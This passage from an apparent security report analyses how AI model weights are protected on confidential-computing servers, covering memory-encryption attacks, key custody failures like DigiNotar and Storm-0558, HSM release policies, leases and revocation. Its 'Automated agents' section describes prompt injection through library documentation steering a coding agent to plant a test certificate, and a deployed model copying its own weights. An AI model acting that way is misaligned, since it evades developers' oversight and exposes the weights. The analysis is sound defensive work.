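SGX on desktop and laptop processors had this kind of protection. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel dropped it on servers to encrypt up to 1 TB of memory instead of 512 MB. Storing an 8-byte counter and an 8-byte tag for every 64 bytes of data would take another 250 GB for 1 TB of memory. The processor also has to protect the counters from rollback, usually with a tree of further counters. If each node covers eight others, the tree has about 12 levels for 1 TB, compared with eight for 512 MB, and a read may have to check several of them.

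Intel's newer server processors have an optional mode that provides integrity but not freshness. Intel says this can provide additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, which redirect memory. It doesn't help against TEE.fail, because the processor can't detect an attacker who only records traffic. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot repair the encryption on existing processors with a microcode update. Sakurai wrote in September 2026 that waiting for a robust hardware fix was not realistic.

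A cheaper partial fix might be to fully protect only a small region of memory. The attestation key, the start-up program and K would fit easily into 512 MB, and everything else could use Intel's integrity mode. This would block the route TEE.fail used to reach the keys. The decrypted weights would still pass through the rest of memory on their way to the GPUs, but recording them there would be much harder than recovering a 32-byte key. This change requires a new processor, so it would not help the 1,280 servers already in place.

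#### Two manufacturers' roots together

The sample policy's broker checks evidence from both the CPU and NVIDIA's GPUs, but breaking the CPU can be enough to expose the weights. TEE.fail shows that the GPU evidence protected the weights only if the CPU evidence was genuine. If each manufacturer's hardware has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, requiring both therefore doesn't reduce the risk to 1 in 10,000, as it would if the weights stayed safe until both failed independently.

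Using Intel and AMD together would have a similar problem, because both use deterministic memory encryption and the same interposer setup worked against both. Splitting K in half between an Intel server and an AMD server would also be pointless if one of them later had to combine the halves, since an attacker could take K from that server's memory.

The second root would add protection only if the GPU itself received the model key from the broker and decrypted the weights inside its own package, so that the CPU handled only ciphertext. NVIDIA's GPUs currently use their permanent keys to sign statements, and the CVM decrypts the weights, so only NVIDIA could make this change. The GPU's firmware would also have to reject any command to send the weights back, because an operator who had broken the CPU would control the driver. An attacker would then need to break the GPU as well, and none of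 the interposer attacks has broken a GPU.

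## How custody of the keys fails

Even if the hardware at every site worked perfectly, an attacker could still read or replace the weights by getting hold of a key that somebody keeps elsewhere. The example deployment depends on eight keys or credentials of this kind:

| Key | Usual holder | Use | What a thief could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's signing key | Release team | Signs each build's manifest | Sign a doctored build, which still needs approval |
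| Approver's keys | Five custodians | Approve a build, three signatures at a time | With three keys, approve any build the developer has signed |
| CA root key | Developer, kept offline | Certifies the developer's signing keys | Create new signing keys that every server accepts |
| Register key | Developer's security team | Signs the list of enrolled servers | Enrol their own server and request K |
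| Policy key | Developer's security team | Signs the release policies for brokers at air-gapped sites | Approve a program that exports the weights |
| Chip maker's root key | Chip maker | Certifies the keys in genuine chips | Pass off an ordinary computer as an enrolled server |
| Master copy of K | Developer or a third party | Source of every wrapped copy | Decrypt any copy of the build |
| Broker administrator's login | Whoever runs the broker | Changes the release policy | Make the broker release K to a machine of their choice |

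The first three keys let a thief change what the servers run, but the developer can recover by replacing them. Any of the other five can expose the weights, which the developer cannot undo.

The approver's certificates should come from a separate root. If the developer's CA issued them too, whoever stole its root key could forge both signatures that a server checks.

### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that browsers trusted worldwide. In 2011 an intruder used its systems to issue false certificates, one of which was used to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) is a report on the breach written for the Dutch government.

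DigiNotar kept its private keys in an HSM in a secured room, on a network that could not be reached directly from the internet. But the firewall allowed many exceptions. An intruder broke into a web server on 17 June, tunnelled through other machines to the CA servers by 1 July, and issued the first false certificate on 10 July.

The intruder could use DigiNotar's keys without copying them. Staff activated each key with a smartcard, and while it was active, anybody in control of the CA server could use it. Some servers needed an active key because they automatically signed lists of revoked certificates. DigiNotar had no records of when staff used the cards.

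DigiNotar detected the breach on 19 July, 32 days after it began. It revoked the false certificates it knew about but missed one for Google, which somebody posted publicly on 28 August. Hoogstraaten and colleagues identified 531 false certificates and could not rule out more, because the intruder had tampered with the logs, which were stored on the servers that issued the certificates. DigiNotar therefore could not vouch for any certificate from those servers, including the genuine ones. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, criticises the company in *Operation Black Tulip* for not reporting the attack immediately and says the attack led to its bankruptcy.

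The equivalent for model weights would be an intruder in the developer's build network who finds the signing HSM active and uses it to sign a doctored model. The servers would still reject the model because it would lack the approver's signature. But if the same HSM held the policy key, the intruder could approve a program that exports the weights. The developer should therefore activate each key only while signing, and send the logs to a separate machine where the signing servers can add entries but not delete them.

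### Storm-0558

In May 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which investigators link to China, began reading the email of senior US officials. It used a Microsoft signing key to forge login tokens, the signed messages that show a user has logged in. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is the US government's account.

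Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. It replaced such keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after the process contributed to a major cloud outage. No alarm warned staff that old keys were still in use. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a software flaw made business and government systems accept it too. The group broke into mailboxes at 22 organisations and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

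The State Department noticed the intrusion on 15 June, at least a month after it began, through an alert it had written itself. The alert used a log that Microsoft then supplied only with a premium licence. The theft of the key went unnoticed for longer, and nobody has established when it happened. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft. In September 2023 it said the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved after a failure. Microsoft then found no dump containing the key, but took six months to correct the statement publicly. If the group stole the key during its known intrusion into Microsoft's network in 2021, the theft went undetected for about two years.

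A stolen model key would be even harder to notice. Storm-0558 had to present its forged tokens to Microsoft's servers, which logged the access. A thief with K and the ciphertext can decrypt the weights on their own computers, so no customer would have a log of it. A developer that doesn't detect the theft of K when it happens will probably never find out.

A stolen signing key is easier to detect. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends that cloud companies record every token they issue and reject any that isn't in the record. The example servers could reject any manifest that isn't in the developer's private log. A forger would then also have to add an entry to the log, and the outside party that copies the log could see it. The Board also recommends changing keys frequently and automatically, limiting each key to one customer, and keeping access logs for at least two years after a key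 expires. Changing K helps less, because the old key still decrypts the old ciphertext.

Microsoft has since moved its token-signing keys into HSMs and virtualization-based protection in Windows, and now replaces them automatically, according to its *Securing our future* (2025). Microsoft's *Secure Future Initiative what's new* reports that by November 2025 the company had also moved about 95 per cent of the virtual machines that sign tokens for its business login system to confidential computing. These changes make a key much harder to copy, but they do less against an intruder like DigiNotar's, who controls a machine with permission to use the key.

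### Test keys in finished products

Secure Boot stops a computer from starting unsigned software. Anyone who has the private half of its master key, the platform key, can change which signatures it accepts. American Megatrends, which writes firmware for many manufacturers, supplied a test platform key with its sample code, apparently expecting each manufacturer to replace it.

Many manufacturers shipped devices with test keys, even though the keys' certificates contained warnings such as "DO NOT TRUST". *PKfail*, a report by the firmware security company Binarly, found test keys in firmware released for almost 900 device models between May 2012 and June 2024. Someone had also posted one of the private keys on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, in a file with a four-character password.

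Binarly (2025) dates the leak to January 2023. According to the conference slides for *PKfail* (2024), the company came across the key while adding a feature to its scanner, and on 17 April 2024 it notified CERT/CC, which coordinates warnings about security flaws. By then the key had been public for about 15 months, and manufacturers had been shipping test keys for almost 12 years. CERT/CC points device owners to a tool that replaces the test keys.

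Replacing a key is much harder when its hash is stored in a chip's fuses. Matrosov and Pagani (2025), in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, describe three leaks of private keys for Intel Boot Guard, which checks a computer's firmware and relies on such a hash. One set appeared on GitHub, a ransomware gang published another, and the third was inside a firmware update package for Clevo computers. Some firmware released in 2025 still relied on leaked keys.

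The EntrySign attack worked because AMD's processors checked microcode with an example key from a NIST publication, which let Google's researchers forge updates without stealing a key.

Test keys could get into the example deployment in a similar way. Engineers need to test the start-up program before the real signing keys are available, so they add test certificates for the developer and the approver to the guest image and keep the matching private keys in the code repository. If nobody removes the certificates, anyone who can read the repository can sign a doctored model that the servers will load.

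Attestation would not detect the mistake, because the developer approved the measurement of an image that included the test certificates. Ordinary testing wouldn't either, because builds with the real signatures load normally. Before approving an image, the developer should try to load a build signed with each test key it has ever used, and check that the image rejects them all.

### Creating and using keys in an HSM

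A key ceremony is a scripted, recorded procedure for creating an important key in front of witnesses. For the developer's CA root key it might go like this:

1. The security team writes a script that lists every command and who will enter it.
2. An operator, five custodians and an outside witness meet in a room with no network connection and check the HSM's seals, serial number and firmware.
3. The HSM generates the key pair, marks the private key as non-exportable and outputs the public key.
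4. The HSM writes an activation code to each custodian's smartcard, so that any three of the five cards can activate the key.
5. Everyone signs a record that includes a hash of the public key, and the custodians lock their cards in separate safes.

The team then records each use of the cards. This makes theft harder and limits the damage from it. Hoogstraaten and colleagues point out that DigiNotar's intruder could not have issued certificates with an inactive key. One of DigiNotar's smartcards had reportedly been in a vault throughout the intrusion, but the company had no records to show that its other keys had not been misused.

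K needs different treatment because it has to reach 1,280 servers. The HSM can hold a permanent master key and use it to encrypt K for storage. When the broker approves a request, the HSM decrypts K internally and re-encrypts it under the server's transport key, so K never appears in the broker's ordinary memory. The machine that encrypts the terabyte of weights does need K in its memory, because most HSMs are too slow to encrypt that much data. That machine should be a CVM that erases K when it finishes.

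### Two-person approval and threshold control

With two-person approval, one person requests a signature and another has to confirm it. Each should calculate the build's root hash on a separate computer. Otherwise an intruder who controls a shared signing program can display the right hash to both people and send a different one to the HSM.

Threshold control extends this to any m people out of n, as with the approver's three signatures out of five. Another method, Shamir's secret sharing, splits one secret into shares. To split a secret S among five people so that any three can recover it, choose two random numbers, a and b, and a prime number p. Person x receives

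f(x) = S + ax + bx² (mod p)

where "mod p" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by p. With S = 6, a = 3, b = 2 and p = 17, the first three people receive 11, 3 and 16. They can recover the secret by calculating

3 × 11 − 3 × 3 + 16 = 40, which leaves 6 after division by 17

Two shares reveal nothing about S, because every possible value of S fits some curve through both points. Real systems use much larger numbers. This method suits backups better than daily signing, because the whole secret exists on one machine whenever somebody reassembles it.

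Suppose each of the approver's five custodians has a 5 per cent chance of compromise, whether by theft, bribery or their own choice. If the five are independent, the chance that an attacker gets at least three keys is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

That is about one forty-third of the risk with a single custodian. But the custodians may have the same employer, HSM model or signing software, and a single failure there could compromise several of them at once:

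| Arrangement | Chance of losing at least three keys |
|---|---|
| All five independent | 0.12% |
| Two share an employer that has a 2% chance of compromise | 0.40% |
| Three share that employer | 2.1% |
| All five use an HSM model with a 1% chance of a serious flaw | 1.1% |

These inputs are guesses, but shared weaknesses clearly matter more than the exact figure for each custodian. No employer, HSM model or signing program should account for three or more of the five keys. The approver therefore needs at least three HSM models, because with only two, a flaw in one model could expose three keys. Using several models costs more and gives the approver more equipment to maintain.

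Requiring more signatures improves security but makes it harder to get an approval. If each custodian is unreachable on one day in ten, independently of the others, the figures are:

| Signatures required | Attacker gets enough keys | Too few custodians on a given day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

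With three of five, there would be about three days a year when the approver could not sign, which is tolerable for a decision it makes every few weeks. Shared weaknesses also affect availability. If a faulty update disabled all five HSMs and the current approval expired before anyone repaired them, none of the 1,280 servers could load the model.

### When an HSM obeys a corrupted policy

People can't approve every release of K because the broker handles about 42 a day, some of them at night. The custodians therefore have to control the policy that the broker applies automatically.

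In the usual arrangement, the HSM checks only that a request comes from the broker. Suppose an intruder steals a broker administrator's login:

1. The intruder adds a program that exports the weights to the approved list and switches off the check against the site's register.
2. They run the program on a genuine server that they own, which produces genuine evidence.
3. The broker finds that the evidence matches the policy, and the HSM encrypts K for the intruder's server.
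4. The intruder restores the old policy.

The master key never left the HSM, and every component worked as designed. The HSM's log shows 43 releases that day instead of 42. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list several ways to take over the account of someone who can edit the policy, including social engineering, a compromised workstation, a leaked access token and recruiting them as a spy.

It is better for the HSM to check the policy and the evidence itself. Some HSMs can run their owner's code. Unmitigated Risk describes policy engines that the blog's author has run this way on nCipher's nShield product line. The code could require three custodians' signatures and a higher version number before accepting a new policy. An intruder with the broker's login could then stop the service but not obtain K. The developer would need to guard the key that authorises changes to the HSM's code just as carefully,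 because anyone who had it could remove the check.

The rules can also differ by type of change. Removing a measurement only makes the policy stricter, so one person should be able to do it immediately. Adding one should require three people and a one-day delay, with a notice to staff who can't edit the policy. The custodians also need a way to skip the delay for an urgent security patch.

### A key store on the customer's premises

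NVIDIA also puts the key-release authority in charge of the reference values and the HSM's configuration. If the customer is that authority, the people the policy is meant to restrain can change the policy and delete the evidence.

The alternative is an HSM that the developer sets up before delivery, with code that accepts only policies signed by the developer's custodians. The difference is in who can make each change:

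| Change | Ordinary key store run by the customer | HSM that accepts only the developer's policies |
|---|---|---|
| Approve another measurement | Customer's administrator | Three of the developer's custodians |
| Restore last year's policy | Customer's administrator, from a backup | Nobody, if the HSM has a version counter |
| Revive an expired policy by changing the clock | Customer's administrator | Nobody, if the HSM has a protected clock |
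| Delete the record of a release | Customer's administrator | Nobody, but the customer can withhold the record |

With the ordinary key store, probably nobody outside the customer would notice a change. The developer can ask for the logs, but the administrator decides what they contain. At a connected site, the HSM can send the developer each log entry as it records it, and a gap in the entry numbers would be a reason to investigate.

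At an air-gapped site, the HSM can link its log entries in a chain:

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ entryᵢ)

Each month a courier collects the log and the latest hash, which the HSM has signed. The developer recalculates the chain, and the result won't match if somebody has deleted or altered an entry. The developer can also compare the number of key releases with the number of server restarts. But copying K takes less than a second, and the developer could take up to a month to learn of the theft.

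HSM makers design their products to resist physical attack, whereas NVIDIA's threat model for the servers excludes it. A well-configured HSM therefore stops a customer's administrator from getting K by editing a settings page, but the customer can still open one of the 64 servers and attack its memory.

### Backups

If the only HSM that holds the master key breaks, the developer can't release K to any more servers. It can encrypt the model again if it still has the plaintext weights. For the most dangerous models, though, it may have destroyed them, and losing the key would then mean losing the model. RAND's SL5 allows no recovery route for lost keys, which a developer that spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training may not accept.

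As a compromise, the developer can keep a second HSM in another city and load the same master key into it during the ceremony. For a third copy, the developer can encrypt the master key under a backup key and divide the backup key into shares. Each copy needs the same protection as the original, because an attacker will choose the least guarded one.

Staff also create copies by accident. Microsoft admitted that its debugging rules had once allowed staff to move crash dumps out of the secure signing environment. A snapshot of the machine that encrypts the weights could contain K, and deleting K from the HSM later would not remove it from the snapshot. Backups of the plaintext weights are worse, because a thief who finds one needs no key.

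### Legal orders

A court or government can order custodians to sign something or hand over a key, and may forbid them from telling anyone. An HSM can't prevent this, because the people who control it would be using it as designed. The order may be legitimate, for example in a criminal investigation, but a government can also use one to obtain weights it could not buy.

Placing the approver's five custodians in different countries provides some protection. If no more than two live in any one country, no single government can compel an approval through its own residents. Their employers' locations matter too, since one American order to an American company can cover its custodians in all five countries. Spreading out the custodians doesn't protect K if the broker and its HSM are in one country, because a government there could order the operator to release K.

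Control of a company can also change quickly. On 3 September 2011, less than a week after the false Google certificate became public, DigiNotar's board gave authority over its operations to a director acting for the Dutch state. This was a reasonable emergency response, but it put a government representative in charge of a company whose keys users worldwide relied on. A developer that leaves keys with a third party should settle in advance what happens to those keys if the company fails, is sold or comes under state control.

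### Automated agents

An AI agent that writes code or manages cloud accounts for the developer can do whatever its login permits. If it can change the guest image and approve the new measurement, it can export the weights without compromising an HSM. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the build environment "an extremely fruitful target" for attackers because its output runs where the weights are decrypted. An attacker might not need to break in, because instructions hidden in a third-party library's documentation could cause an agent to add a test certificate or a debugging function.

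A second agent's review of the first doesn't count as two-person approval if both run on the same model, because the same text may mislead both. Human custodians face the same problem if they rely on the same agent to inspect a build before they sign. If three of the five used the same agent, and an attacker had a 2 per cent chance of deceiving it, the risk of a bad approval would rise to about 2.1 per cent, as it does when custodians share an employer.

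The agent may also run on the model whose weights these keys protect. If that model behaved in ways the developer did not intend, it could have the means to copy itself.

Agents can still do much of the work, including proposing new images and policies, but their logins should not let them approve one, change the HSM's settings or read K. Approval should require a person with a physical card. If an agent sends 50 changes a day, that person may start approving them without looking, so the developer should group changes into a few releases and have a separate team rebuild each image from source to check that the measurement matches.

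## Updating models, revoking devices and responding to a leak

Once a deployment is running, the developer will have to replace models, approve firmware updates, remove broken servers and possibly deal with a leaked key. The work each task takes depends mostly on whether the model key K has to change. If it does, the developer has to encrypt the weights again and send every affected site a new copy. Otherwise, the developer can keep the same ciphertext and change only who may receive K.

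Wrapping a new key for all 1,280 servers in the example produces 328 kilobytes of data, or about 16 kilobytes per site. New ciphertext is a terabyte per site, which takes about 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit link.

| Event | What to sign again | What to wrap again | What to encrypt again |
|---|---|---|---|
| New build | Manifest, approval and release policy | A new key, for every server | The whole model |
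| Firmware update | Release policy | Usually nothing | Nothing |
| Broken server | Register of enrolled servers | The existing key, for the replacement | Nothing, unless the key may have leaked |
| Leaked model key | Release policy and the hashes of the encrypted files | A new key, for every trusted server at the affected sites | Each affected customer's copy |

### A new build

Suppose version 9 of the model is ready to replace version 8:

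1. The developer signs the manifest, and the approver signs its statement.
2. The developer encrypts the weights under new keys and sends the ciphertext to the sites, whose servers keep running version 8.
3. The custodians sign a release policy that allows version 9. Sites with static wrapping receive their wrapped keys.
4. Each site restarts its servers in batches.
5. The developer withdraws version 8's keys from the policy.

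The 13 minutes cover only the transfer into the site. If each server keeps its own copy and all 64 fetch it from one machine with a 10-gigabit connection, copying to the servers takes another 14 hours. If each server that has a copy instead passes it to another, the number of copies doubles every 13 minutes, and all 64 have one after about 80 minutes.

NVIDIA makes the developer responsible for retiring old keys. If the developer retires them too early, any server that crashes before it has been upgraded can't decrypt its weights when it restarts. The developer should also keep version 8's keys in the HSM for a while. Then, if version 9 fails and the approver approves the old files again, the sites can go back to the ciphertext they already have.

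### A firmware update that changes measurements

A firmware update doesn't affect the weights, but the broker will refuse every updated server until the developer approves the new measurements. The developer should first update a test server that holds no secret weights and record its measurements. The custodians then sign a policy that accepts both the old and new measurements, and the sites update their servers in batches. A second policy removes the old measurements on an announced date.

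The overlap keeps the model running during the update, but it also lets an operator stay on the old firmware and exploit its flaws. A few days of overlap is enough for an urgent security fix, and a routine update can have a month.

With static wrapping, if a chip's device key depends on its firmware, the developer has to wrap K for the new device key before the site installs a firmware update. Otherwise, the server will not be able to load the model after the update.

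Measurements can also change without an update. NVIDIA repairs some Hopper GPUs by permanently switching off faulty memory channels, which changes what the GPU reports about itself. Drivers older than version 550.127.05 don't recognise the repair, so a repaired GPU fails attestation even though nobody has tampered with it. Installing a newer driver fixes this. If an operator asks for an exception instead, the developer should refuse, because a dishonest operator could give the same explanation for a tampered GPU.

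### A server reported broken

A server may break because a fan has died or because somebody has opened it to attack the memory. In either case, the developer first removes it from the register, so that the broker refuses its next request, and then finds out what happened.

If the server simply failed, the site enrols a replacement. With static wrapping, the developer also sends a 256-byte wrapped key, and somebody should destroy the old server's security chip, which can still unwrap K. If there are signs of an attack, the developer has to assume K has leaked, because the server had K in its memory each time it started.

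Sometimes the chip maker withdraws approval of a GPU or its software. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises anyone whose GPU certificate has been revoked to stop using the GPU and replace it. If NVIDIA has revoked a driver or firmware version, the owner only has to install a different version.

### A suspected leak of the model key

The developer might find K on the internet, or see a release in the HSM's log that no server restart explains. It should then:

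1. stop releasing K, while letting running servers continue;
2. take the old ciphertext off every mirror it controls;
3. find out how K leaked and close that route;
4. encrypt the weights under a new key, sign the hashes of the new files and send them to the affected sites; and
5. release the new key only to servers that pass a fresh check.

Suspicion alone is enough to justify the first step, since it affects only servers that restart. NVIDIA asks whoever shuts off key release to record the reason, what the shutoff affected and how staff will approve the recovery. The second step is urgent because a thief who has K can download the terabyte as quickly as a customer can. If the developer skips the third step, the new key may leak in the same way.

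Wrapping K again achieves nothing because the thief already has K. Re-encrypting the weights helps only if the thief has K without the ciphertext, for example after a break-in at the broker. A thief at a customer's site probably has both, and can decrypt the old files whatever the developer sends out later. If the plaintext weights have already leaked, re-encrypting them is mostly wasted effort, and the developer should concentrate on protecting the next build.

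The approver doesn't have to sign again if the developer lists the hashes of the encrypted files in a separate statement, because the unencrypted weights haven't changed.

### How the broker learns about a revoked chip

The developer maintains the register, so the broker can apply a change immediately. Revoking the certificates inside the chips depends on the chip maker, which can publish revocations in two ways.

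A revocation list is a signed file naming every certificate the maker has withdrawn. The broker downloads it and uses it until the next issue. This lets the broker check certificates offline, but the list won't include revocations made since the last download.

In an online status check, the broker queries one certificate at a time and receives a signed response, usually through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). NVIDIA's service returns "good", "revoked" or "unknown", according to its *API Documentation*. NVIDIA's *Releases* shows that the service has covered H100 GPUs, their drivers and their firmware since July 2023, and the switches between GPUs since August 2024. The broker should refuse a server unless the response is "good". It also needs a rule for certificates on hold, for which NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists a warning message. It is safer to refuse the server until NVIDIA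 resolves the hold.

Even an online answer can be out of date. In a sample from 2024, NVIDIA's answer was valid for 24 hours, and the request left out the random number that would have shown the answer was fresh. Programs can reuse such answers. According to NVIDIA's *OCSP Client*, the company's client software can store one until it expires or until a time limit set by the user, whichever comes first. If fast revocation matters more than reducing load, a broker should set this limit to minutes.

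An air-gapped site needs a local copy of certificate status and reference values. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes a local store for this data, called Trust Outpost. NVIDIA (2026) requires companies that cache the data for their own customers to publish how often they cache it and to tell those customers promptly about revocations.

If a courier brings new revocation responses once a month and each is valid for a day, the site's broker has to accept expired responses or refuse every request for most of the month. A one-way link into the site would allow daily updates. Some customers will reject even that, and the developer then has to accept that a revoked GPU may keep passing attestation there for a month.

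### A 24-hour lease

Revoking a server at the broker takes effect only when the server makes its next request, which may be weeks away if it restarts once a month. The developer could send the server a stop command, but the operator carries the server's network traffic and can block the command. With a lease, the server stops unless it receives a renewal, so blocking the network doesn't keep it running.

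Suppose a lease lasts 24 hours and each server renews it every six. If the developer revokes a site just after a renewal, the site keeps access for almost 24 hours. If the broker fails, an honest server that was about to renew has 18 hours left, and one that has just renewed has 24. A longer lease extends both periods:

| Lease | Renewed every | Longest use after revocation | Shortest outage that stops a running server | Renewals per day, whole fleet |
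|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 45 minutes | 122,880 |
| 24 hours | 6 hours | 24 hours | 18 hours | 5,120 |
| 7 days | 42 hours | 7 days | 5¼ days | 731 |
| 30 days | 7½ days | 30 days | 22½ days | 171 |

Caching status answers adds to the delay. With a 24-hour cache and a 24-hour lease, a revoked GPU can stay in service for nearly two days. If the broker caches a "good" answer just before NVIDIA revokes the GPU, it may renew that server's lease almost 24 hours later, and the renewal lasts another 24 hours.

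For connected sites, 24 hours seems reasonable, because engineers can usually repair a broker in 18 hours. About 32 of the 1,280 servers would restart during that time and be unable to load the model, but the rest would keep working. A hospital may want a week. The developer can also arrange a backup service that signs renewals but never holds K, which protects honest customers from an outage without creating another place to steal the key. The backup needs the current list of revoked sites, or the operator of a revoked site could use it to renew after the main broker refuses.

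HashiCorp's *Lease, renew, and revoke*, documentation for a key-management product, describes a service that can grant a shorter lease than the client requests and lets an administrator revoke a whole group of leases at once, such as all those for site 7. The service can also cancel an ordinary database password, but it can't cancel a model key that a server has already used.

The length of a lease matters less than what the server does when it ends. The server has to erase the key, as the Weight Custody Manifest requires, and also the decrypted weights, which are still in the GPUs. The Agentic AI Foundation cautions that a program can mark a lease as expired without having cleared the memory. The server also needs a clock that the operator can't slow down or stop. Otherwise the operator could pause the CVM and resume it after the developer had forgotten about it, and the lease would still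 appear to be running.

Renewals also need their own policy. If the start-up program changes the server's measurements after it receives K, the renewal policy has to match the changed measurements. A renewal should return only a signed permit, never the key.

### What a lease cannot recall

A lease works because the approved software checks it. It doesn't stop somebody who has copied K or the plaintext weights out of the server, because they don't use that software and the calculation W = D(K, C) doesn't depend on a permit, a register or a date.

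The TEE.fail attack takes about 15 minutes, so even a one-hour lease gives a prepared operator enough time. A shorter lease mainly helps against customers who use the model as intended but have lost the right to do so, for example because they stopped paying.

Revocation can still keep a thief from getting the next build. If the developer finds out which server leaked version 8 and excludes that server from later updates, the thief will have only version 8.

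### Revoking devices that never connect

At an air-gapped site with static wrapping, the developer can revoke a device only by not wrapping the next build's key for it. Broadcast encryption is the study of how to exclude devices efficiently when one message goes to many receivers.

The simplest way to revoke a device is to wrap the key separately for every device that remains. With millions of disc players, the wrapped keys would take up too much of each disc. *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* (Naor, Naor and Lotspiech) describes a method that needs very few wrapped keys. It puts the devices at the ends of a tree's branches and wraps the key once for each group of the form "everyone on this branch except those on that smaller branch".

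Take eight devices, numbered 1 to 8. To revoke device 3, the sender wraps the key once, for "everyone except 3". To revoke devices 1 and 3, it wraps the key three times:

- for devices 1 and 2, except 1;
- for devices 3 and 4, except 3; and
- for all eight, except 1 to 4.

In general, revoking r devices takes at most

2r − 1 wrapped keys

however many devices there are. In simulations, the average was about 1.25r. A simpler version, which can use only whole branches, needs up to r log₂(N/r) for N devices.

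Each device has to be able to calculate the key for every group it belongs to, but not for any group that excludes it. The sender gives each branch a random label and uses a one-way function to calculate labels for the smaller branches inside it. A device receives the labels of the branches next to its own path through the tree. From these it can calculate the key for "everyone except X" for any X that doesn't include itself. It has to store

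½ (log₂ N)² + ½ log₂ N + 1

labels. The example fleet fits in a tree with 2,048 places, which requires 67 labels per server.

The developer would need at most 127 wrapped keys to revoke 64 servers scattered across the fleet, but only one if the servers are all at one site and share a branch. Naor and colleagues calculated that their method could revoke about 250,000 players using the 3 MB reserved on a DVD Audio disc, compared with about 10,000 for the method then in use.

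The savings matter little for 1,280 servers. In its basic form, the method also shares a weakness with fused symmetric secrets, which is that the developer has to guard a copy of the secrets. Separate public keys are simpler and safer for a fleet of this size. Disc players are a better test of revocation itself, because manufacturers sold them in large numbers to people who wanted to break them.

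### What happened to AACS

The Advanced Access Content System (AACS) is an encryption system for films on Blu-ray and HD DVD discs. Every disc carries a Media Key Block, which AACS LA's *Advanced Access Content System* (2019) defines as data that lets any player calculate a common key if it has the right secret keys and has not been revoked. The common key unlocks the title keys, which encrypt the films. The block uses the subset-difference method to exclude revoked players. AACS revokes a player by changing the block on new discs, so the player can still decrypt old ones.

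In February 2007 somebody published a key extracted from a player. The first discs to exclude the leaked keys were not due until 22 May, because the licence gave manufacturers 90 days' notice before a revocation. People who got the discs early confirmed that the leaked keys no longer worked. But on 17 May, five days before the official release, SlySoft updated its copying software to decrypt them. According to *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007), a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, SlySoft had apparently extracted a key from a different player and kept it secret until AACS had revoked the others. An attacker with several such keys could use them one at a time, switching after each revocation.

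Independent Security Evaluators' *Content Protection for Optical Media* (2005) argued that revoking one device at a time is practical only if breaking each device is rare or expensive, and that an attacker who has broken one player of a given model may be able to break the next cheaply. The example fleet has the same weakness, because a site has 64 identical servers. If the operator extracts the attestation key from one server and the developer revokes it, the operator can repeat the attack on the next.

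The value of revocation therefore depends on how fast each side acts. Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* guessed that attackers would need about three weeks to extract keys from each new version of the player software, and argued that at such speeds AACS would gain little from revoking keys. Chaos Computer Club's *Full AACSess*, the description of a conference talk, reports that attackers later found new keys in software updates and in PlayStation 3 firmware.

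For 4K discs, AACS switched to a secret specification and, on PCs, moved decryption inside Intel's SGX. The one licensed program, CyberLink's PowerDVD, accepted machines with out-of-date security because making every customer install a firmware update was impractical. *SGX.Fail: How Stuff Gets eXposed* describes how researchers ran PowerDVD on an outdated machine, extracted the machine's attestation keys and used them to obtain the keys for AACS's second version. A developer would make the same mistake if it left old firmware on the approved list for its customers' convenience, and it would have less excuse because it can ask 20 sites to update.

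### The HDCP master key

High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) encrypts video on the cable between a player and a television. A central authority used one master key to calculate each device's private key from its public key. According to Silicon UK's *Intel Admits Theft Of Copy Protection Protocol*, somebody posted the master key online in September 2010, and two days after the first reports Intel, which had developed HDCP, confirmed that the key was genuine.

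Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* explains that anyone with the master key could create keys for new devices that looked licensed, or recover the private keys of existing devices by eavesdropping when they connect. Revocation is useless against such an attacker, who can create a new identity whenever an old one is blocked. The master key may not have been stolen, since a 2001 paper had shown how to reconstruct it from a modest number of device keys.

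A chip maker's root key has a similar role in the example deployment. If it leaked, an attacker could create certificates for chips that don't exist. The developer could detect a forged GPU certificate by checking it against the register, which contains the public half of each GPU's permanent key. The register offers less protection for Intel's CPUs, because their attestation keys change with security updates.

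TechSpot reported that Intel responded to the leak by pointing to its several hundred licensees and to the legal remedies against anyone selling circumvention devices. This response can be enough against a company selling copying devices in shops, but it is little use against a foreign intelligence service.

### Films and models

In some ways, a model developer is better placed than the film studios. It knows who its 20 customers are and can refuse a server the same day, without waiting for factories to press new discs. It can also write contracts that don't require the three months' notice the AACS licensing body had to give manufacturers.

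A leaked model has much worse consequences than a leaked film, though. A film earns much of its money soon after release, so protection that lasts a few weeks may still pay for itself. People can only watch a pirated copy, so the studio loses at most the sales it replaces. Somebody who steals a model can run it for years, train it further, remove its safeguards and use it in ways that harm people who never dealt with the developer.

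Film pirates also tended to reveal themselves by posting keys on forums and selling software, so the studios knew they had a problem and could examine the evidence. A government or company that steals weights has good reason to use them secretly, so the developer may never learn of the theft and begin revocation.

### Tracing the source of a leak

If each customer has a separate key, a key that appears online shows which site it was meant for, but not who leaked it. All 64 servers at the site had the key, and so did the broker and the machine that encrypted the files. An outsider who broke into any of them could have published it, possibly to embarrass the customer. A careful thief will publish only the decrypted weights, without the key that would link them to a site.

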